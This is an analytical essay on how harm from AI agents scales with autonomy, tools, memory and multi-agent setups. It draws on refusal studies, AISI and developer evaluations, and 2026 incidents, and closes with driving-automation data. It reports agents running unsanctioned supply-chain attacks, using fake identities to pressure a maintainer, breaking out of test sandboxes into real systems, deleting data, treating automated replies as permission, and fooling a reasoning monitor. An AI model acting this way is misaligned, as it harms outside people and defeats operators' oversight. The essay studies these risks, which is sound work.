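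Agents also fail unevenly, which average failure rates don't show. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding a "useful null model", not a confirmed law. They cite Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. If 95 runs out of 100 lose nothing and five lose $10,000 each, the average loss is $500, close to the $495 in the invoice example. But preventing these losses would mean finding the five derailed runs, whereas the invoice errors could occur in any run.

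### Self-correction

Agents correct some of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without outside help. The median fix took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but one fix took 78 steps.

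In the 100-step invoice example, an agent that fixed 54.8% of its errors would have an expected loss of about $235. The errors it never fixed would account for $224 of this, and the errors it fixed for about $11 if each lasted two steps. Self-correction at this rate would halve the loss, but the loss would still grow faster than the number of steps.

Better models may correct more of their own errors. On desktop tasks where several models made errors at some point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes instead that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix. In its small test, a Claude model detected 10% of its own errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. Feedback may explain the difference, because an agent on a website can see that it has opened the wrong page, but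 a model that rereads its own answer gets no new information.

Fixing only some errors doesn't seem to help much. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. One unfixed error may be enough to ruin a task, which is the assumption behind the first formula. But every run in which agents fixed only some errors contained at least two, so these tasks may have been harder to begin with.

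### Memory, tools and permissions

If a language model that only produces text invents a file path, no file is at risk unless somebody uses that path. But an agent might run a deletion command on it, as Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*.

Memory lets a mistake outlast the task in which it occurred. In the invoice example, ten separate 10-step tasks have an expected loss of $45 if the agent starts afresh each time. If it saves its errors in memory and reuses them, the ten tasks behave like one 100-step task, and the expected loss is $495. Su and colleagues note that text an attacker plants in memory may also look harmless at first and cause harm only in a later task.

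An agent can also lose important instructions during a long task. Software often shortens the record of the task to fit the model's limited input, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that this can erase safety instructions given at the start. For example, the software can easily drop an instruction never to touch the production database if the database hasn't come up for 200 steps.

Tools can be more dangerous in combination than separately. An agent that can both read customer records and send e-mail can leak the records to a stranger, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. An agent with three sources of private data and three ways to send data out has nine possible routes for a leak, and one with six of each has 36. The number of possible routes grows faster than the number of tools, but it doesn't measure how likely a leak is.

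New tools can also make an agent safer on average. For example, a tool that checks whether a file exists may stop the agent from acting on an invented path. Sinha and colleagues note that tools can shift work from an unreliable model to a reliable program. But a new permission can't improve the worst possible outcome, because the agent can still do everything it could before.

Su and colleagues compare traditional AI, language models and agents in eight areas, such as memory, tool use and data privacy. They rate agents as high risk in all eight, language models in one and traditional AI in none. These ratings are judgements, although the survey introduces the comparison as a way to quantify how threats evolve. They rate traditional AI's actions as low risk because, they say, its output stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the output of Knight Capital's router did not.

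Permissions have no natural unit, so there is usually no answer to whether harm rises at an increasing rate as an agent gets more access. A sudden jump in harm is more plausible, for example when an agent first gets permission to delete data.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The size of such a jump depends on whether somebody can reverse the action. If an operator can undo a mistake with probability v at cost c, and otherwise loses L, the average severity is:

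v × c + (1 − v) × L

Suppose a deleted database costs $200 if it can be restored and $50,000 if it can't. If restoring it works 95% of the time, the average severity is $2,690, and $2,500 of that comes from the 5% of cases where it fails. If it works 99% of the time, the average severity is $698.

A backup limits severity only if the agent can't delete it too. *HARP* (2026), a paper on how harm spreads among agents, mentions a coding agent that reportedly deleted both a company's production data and its backups with a single request to another program. The backups shared a point of failure with the data.

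Errors can also become harder to reverse over time. An operator who keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to reverse an error discovered on day 31, unless she has saved an older copy elsewhere. Some actions are immediately irreversible, such as sending a password to a stranger. Su and colleagues call for a record of what the agent executes, a way to roll changes back, and controls on dangerous actions. With these in place, an agent could take hundreds of steps without much risk of a very large loss, although a person might still spend a long time correcting its errors.

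### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

A group of k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two agents, 10 for five and 45 for ten. The number of pairs is convex in k, but it measures possible channels for errors to spread, not how many errors spread or how much harm they cause. Many systems also have fewer channels than pairs. For example, ten agents have only nine channels if one coordinates the others and they communicate only with it.

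The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known account of why connections can be dangerous. Perrow argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each part quickly affects the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

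Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Operators therefore misunderstood the problem and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they led to a partial meltdown.

Accidents are rarer when they require two failures, but the risk can then grow faster than the number of parts. If each part fails 1% of the time and any two failures together cause an accident, ten parts have an expected 0.0045 dangerous pairs of failures, and twenty have 0.019. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the risk. Most pairs are probably harmless, though, and Perrow did not offer a formula. His account is more useful for identifying what to change. Adding a delay before one agent acts on another's message, or requiring a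 person to approve the action, loosens the coupling. But Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity, which would apply to an agent that oversees the others.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control, reply that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Air travel also became much safer while cockpits became more automated. This record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's theory. However, air traffic control and airlines had decades to learn from their failures, and groups of AI agents are new.

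### Experiments with several agents

Whether an error grows as it passes between agents depends on what each agent does with it. If every agent multiplies the error it receives by 1.2, the error is about 2.5 times as large after five handovers, and it keeps growing by more each time until it reaches a limit, such as every statement being wrong. If every agent multiplies it by 0.8, about a third is left after five handovers, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero.

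Experiments have found both patterns. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed text along chains of three agents and scored its unsupported or incorrect claims. The score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, or about 20% per handover. Factual consistency and quality also fell slightly, so the later agents may have removed some correct material along with the errors.

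In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), by contrast, bias grew along the chain. The agent that wrote the final summary was significantly more biased than the one that gave the first judgement. Perhaps the next agent can correct a false claim that conflicts with its own information, but finds nothing to correct in a slight preference. This is only a guess, because the two papers also used different tasks.

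*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in the messages they receive, and used this to predict how errors affect the whole system. The study tested six ways of organising agents, with three base models and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. This suggests that an operator could learn a lot about a group's weaknesses by testing its members separately.

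Comparing the first and last agents in a chain doesn't show whether a group is better or worse than one agent, because the last agent benefits from extra work. A single agent might have improved its draft as much by revising it twice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by comparing a single agent with four team designs, using the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table gives the change in success rate relative to the single agent on five kinds of task.

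| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On financial tasks, the best team, whose agents could research different aspects of a question at the same time, cut the failure rate from 65% to 37%. On planning tasks, the worst team raised the failure rate from 43% to 83%. A single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used up the budget without helping.

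Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams whose agents work independently, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

The number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the size of a team about tripled the turns. If each turn carried a fixed risk of harm, risk would rise just as steeply. But the extra turns can include checks that catch errors, and Kim and colleagues measured failed tasks, not damage. A failed attempt to craft a wall does almost no harm, and a team that completes its task could still delete something along the way.

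*HARP* comes closer to measuring damage, but it studies attacks, not ordinary mistakes. It divides the harm across a whole run by the harm at the point of attack. This ratio was clearest when an attacker compromised a single specialist agent, while attacks that persisted in memory did the most damage overall. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more harm. An attack that does $10 of harm at its target and $100 in total has a ratio of 10, while one that does $1,000 at its target and $2,000 in total has a ratio of 2.

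## What tests and incidents show about AI agents

The most direct way to measure how much risk the authority to act adds is to give one model the same requests twice, once as a chat assistant that can only write answers and once as an agent with tools. Researchers have mostly done this with harmful requests and counted compliance as a failure. That is a narrower kind of failure than a wrong invoice or a misread log, but it is easy to score.

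### One model, with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of models in chat and as agents, in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks that come with the tools for carrying them out. The wording of each request stayed the same whether the model was in a chat without tools or acting as an agent with the relevant tools and an instruction to carry out the request.

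| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |

Every model refused less often as an agent, and the average refusal rate across the eight fell from 92% to 53%.

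Rodríguez and colleagues also tested the steps in between. Instructions that encouraged tool use, without providing any tools, had no consistent effect. When the model could see the tools but had to answer in text, the average refusal rate fell to 77%, or to 69% if the surrounding instructions also told it to call tools. When the model was ordered to act, the rate fell to 53%. So roughly half of the drop came from the model seeing the tools, before anyone asked it to use them.

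Srivastava and Sah's loss formula assumes that a system fails equally often however much authority it has, but that assumption doesn't hold here. If complying with a harmful request counts as a failure, the average probability of failure, P(F), rises from 8% to 47% on identical requests. The propagation probability presumably rises too, because the output is now a command instead of a paragraph, so two of the formula's three factors increase. But most requests are harmless, so the practical effect depends on how often the system receives harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, failures rise from about 8 to about 47 per million requests.

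Three of the model families in the table include a smaller and a larger model. If size stands in for capability, each pair is a rough version of the 2×2 experiment that would show whether authority and capability interact. Being an agent raised compliance by 43 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and 67 for the larger one, and by 16 and 27 points for the two Gemma models. But for Llama, the increase was 84 points for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. Size is a crude measure of capability and three pairs are very few, but these results don't support a general rule that authority adds more risk to a more capable model.

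Some of the gap could come from a difference in scoring. In chat, Rodríguez and colleagues had another language model judge whether the answer was a refusal, while in the conditions with tools they looked for calls to the relevant functions. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons first might refuse more consistently.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 384 matched harmful requests each, drawn from finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected patient data. Their main result, shown in the last column below, is that 10% to 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

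| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

The last column counts only changes for the worse. A model that complied at random half the time in both settings would score 50%, even though the tools had made no difference. The first two columns give a fuller comparison. In three of the five models, unsafe calls were less common than failures to refuse in chat.

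That doesn't show that tools made those three models safer. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, so it was probably more a poor agent than a careful one. The two columns also measure different things, since a chat answer may be too vague to help anybody. The requests weren't identical either, because Gupta and colleagues reworded them to name specific tools.

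Safety reminders in the instructions cut the figure in the last column from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Both teams built on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which found a similar gap in more advanced models. The paper also cites an older result in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that it refused in chat. But people had rewritten those requests, so the tools weren't the only change.

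*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take in images as well as text. On three sets of safety tests, the models failed to refuse harmful requests more often with tools than without. The paper suggests that this happens because the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusal, which fits this explanation.

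The software that turns a model into an agent can add protection as well as remove it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared language models on their own with the same models inside several research agents. Some of these agents complied with direct harmful requests more often than the underlying model, while others complied about as often or less. Systems described as "with tools" can therefore differ in how safely they respond.

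The chat columns show that even without tools, the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested failed to refuse between a quarter and more than half of the harmful requests. A person can act on a written answer, so only part of the harm that agents do counts as marginal risk.

### The same authority with different models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has instead compared different models while keeping the agent's authority fixed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models that AISI tested in simulated security challenges. A supply-chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who use it. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, and the software was outside the scope of the test.

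GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, in 29.2%. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

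All three models were agents, so the 23-percentage-point difference between Astra and Sol arose entirely within the fifth stage of automation. A curve with one point per stage cannot show this difference, and comparing a chat system based on Sol with an agent based on Astra would not separate the difference between the models from the effect of authority.

Astra is more capable than Sol at attacking computer networks, but that does not by itself show that it is more dangerous. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported on a test in which agents had to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. The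 network had no security team to respond, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Because the attack was the assigned task, the test measured what the models can do, not whether they stay within their instructions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up on eight models, separates the two much better. It puts each model in the same scenario, reports how often it tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the test's scope, and classifies the reasons models gave for not going ahead.

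| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
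| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, made an attempt about 200 times less often. It is unlikely to be that much less capable, so the more likely cause is training or some other change in its dispositions.

The two models at 0% also differ in an important way. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, so it might well attack where the obstacles are lower, or if somebody gave it better tools. A low rate that depends on a lack of ability or opportunity could rise as soon as the agent gets more access. (A model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, so this is suggestive evidence at best.)

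The ranking also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures from one simulation of 54,218 tasks, which produced 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If both models ran the full set, that is about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks, the reverse of AISI's ranking.

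The two results can both be right, because Astra could break restrictions less often across a broad range of tasks and still be more likely to do so in a difficult security challenge. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the favourable figure, but it also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, since a model may behave differently once it notices signs that its environment isn't real.

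In the Astra runs, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An agent that stops to ask is nominally at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where nothing happens until a person approves, but if nobody reads the request, the agent has the authority of a system several levels higher.

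### A test with a live internet connection

In July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

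| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rates are 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, and Mythos 5 was also the worse of the two in the later simulations. The other five models had no cases in 44 combined runs, but their true overall rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the rate for any single model could be higher. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the count for Mythos 5 partly reflects a single chain of events.

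AISI's own set-up contributed to what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised AISI had run such agents without restricting their network access. Given that and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

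This objection is a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as the general rate at which agents misbehave. It doesn't count against the idea that authority matters, because it depends on the open connection having made the difference. Without that connection, the same agents would have had no real maintainer to deceive. AISI kept the internet off when it ran its harder network test later in the year, so nothing the models attempted there could reach anyone outside.

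It is less clear whether the agents understood that the people were real. AISI called the evidence mixed in August. In October, Anthropic published a review of the same behaviour, summarised in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model that the developers were real. If that finding is right, a clearer prompt would probably not have been enough to stop it.

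### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The number of agents made the attack larger, but nobody can tell how much the group added without a run in which a single agent had the same task and access.

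California sued OpenAI over the attack in November and alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The weight of this accusation depends on what California counts as a loss of control.

Anthropic has published a detailed assessment of four incidents of its own. In each, an outside partner had built a security evaluation and told the model that it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Four different Claude models then got into real systems:

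- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 took a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to third parties, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
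- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the three incidents it knew about in July as closer to operational failures, because the models' outputs repeatedly described everything as a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, but it proceeded much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so better information would have helped in that case.

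In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. By October, OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, an agent made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. In another, an agent given a task to look up public information changed an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data.

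None of these harms could have come directly from a system that only writes text. A chat model given the same security exercise might have produced the same plan of attack, but a tester would have had to carry it out, and would presumably have noticed that the target was a real company. In these cases, moving from advice to action removed the last person who could have stopped the attack before it reached a stranger's computer.

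These incidents show much less about agents in ordinary use, because most come from security tests in which somebody had told the agent to attack something and removed some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have made a difference. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers that watch its coding agent when it runs without approval would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Known incidents are easier to catch than new ones, so these results probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work.

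In at least one incident unrelated to security testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it. Filling in a web form takes very little capability, so the system's permission to act explains the incident better than its intelligence does, as was also the case with Knight Capital's old code.

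### Incidents per what?

Like the incident databases, these reports lack a measure of exposure. Anthropic comes closest, but the rate depends heavily on which of its figures one uses. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it thought the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident separately, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. With the fourth incident included, the rate is seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. AISI's figure for July was one run in 12.

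These rates measure different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a stranger, so including them makes agents look safer than they are when they have the opportunity. The 141,000 evaluations are a better denominator, but if most of them were properly cut off from the internet, the rate among the exposed ones was much higher than one in 23,500. AISI's rate applies to difficult attacks with an open connection and no classifiers, conditions that very few users will ever set up.

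The number of incidents is uncertain too. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but Anthropic disclosed it only in September. Most of the cases on OpenAI's list date from May or June, but the company found or published them months later. Incidents are even harder for outsiders to identify. The research group Transluce found apparently failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website and considered them consistent with OpenAI's agents, but couldn't confidently attribute them. Incident counts for the second half of 2026 will therefore probably keep growing for some time, and part of any apparent rise will come from companies searching harder.

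### How much authority agents have in ordinary use

Developers can also measure exposure by looking at what their customers let agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

| Property of the tool call | Share |
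|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears to be irreversible | 0.8% |

So the typical action has some protection and is reversible. Irreversible actions are a small share of the total, but that is less reassuring for long tasks. If they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one of them. They are surely not spread evenly, and most do no damage, judging by Anthropic's example of one, sending an e-mail to a customer.

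Actions that are both irreversible and unsupervised matter most for the propagation probability. If irreversible actions were as likely as others to have no person involved, about 0.2% of the calls, or roughly 2,200 in the sample, would be both. The real number could be much lower, because operators have the most reason to require approval for irreversible actions. However, a person who was involved "in some way" did not necessarily check the action.

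Operators seem to give agents less autonomy where mistakes would do more harm. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were evaluations. Harm rates in ordinary use could make autonomy look safer than it is, because highly autonomous actions are rarely high-risk ones.

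But supervision doesn't always increase with the difficulty of the work. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which included looking for unknown security flaws. Approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to move from checking each action to watching and stepping in. It's unknown whether this catches as many errors, and the older experiments on monitoring give some reason to doubt that it does.

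The longest periods that agents work without contact with a person are also getting longer. A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period studied. But the longest 0.1% of turns went from at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, even though the agent stayed at the same one of the five stages. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, which suggests that better models were not the only reason users gave the agent more authority.

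Anthropic acknowledges several limits to these figures. They cover one developer, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Agents that make more calls count for more in the results. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept people from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic also can't see what its customers do with an agent's output, so a person may later review an action that looks unsupervised, and what looks like a real trade may be a simulation.

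Usage data like this could still show how much agents are used, which the incident reports don't. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so a developer can study use on a large scale. To estimate risk, the developer would also have to record which actions did harm, and compare actions that a person reviewed with similar ones that nobody reviewed. Harmful actions may be too rare to study in the samples published so far. If one in every million tool calls did harm, a sample of 998,481 calls would contain about one harmful call.

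## Driving, where crash rates exist at several levels

Crashes are rare too, but miles driven are recorded, so driving is one of the few fields where researchers can calculate harm relative to exposure at more than one level of automation. The usual levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | Who drives | Who monitors the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
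| 1 | The person, while the system helps with steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed | The person, all the time |
| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | The system, but the person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system, with no person needed |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system |

A Level 2 car steers and brakes by itself while the driver watches for mistakes, so the step from advice to action comes before Level 2. Between Levels 2 and 4, the main change is how much the system depends on a person to catch its errors.

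Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars don't exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. The useful crash rates are therefore for Levels 2 and 4.

### Level 2: the car steers and the driver watches

IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims to compare cars of the same make with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, did not reduce claims further. Neither did ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, which also keeps the car in its lane. BMW's Level 2 system also added no significant benefit beyond that of the features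 bundled with it (IIHS, 2024).

Claims data could hide a benefit of Level 2 systems, because they don't record the type of road and people use these systems mostly on freeways. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that Level 2 could prevent. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. At face value, ProPILOT Assist and its cruise control prevented a quarter of the crashes that emergency braking didn't.

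This lower crash rate conflicts with the claims data, but Cicchino gives a good reason to doubt that the system caused it. The advantage persisted on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

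Neither data set shows whether the system was on when a car crashed. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles, halving the crash rate while it was on would reduce total crashes by only about 5%, and raising that rate by half would increase them by only about 5%. The studies could easily miss either change. They give no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes, but they don't show that it is harmless either.

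Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. From July 2021 to November 2023, the reports covered more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance and nearly 340 of cars with fully automated systems, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). These counts don't show which is more dangerous, because far more cars have driver assistance and NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

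*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that Tesla publishes crash rates for its own Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and concludes that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver. Two American senators dispute such claims in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation. They write that Tesla compares its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. It also compares its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, and counts a crash only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. All of these choices would make the system look safer.

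The type of road can also distort such comparisons. Cicchino notes that interstates accounted for 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes. Cars that used a system only on interstates would therefore appear to crash 62% less often than average, even if the system had no effect.

### What drivers do at Level 2

Drivers behave differently when they only supervise the automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared Level 2 with manual driving. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

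| Measure | Change at Level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

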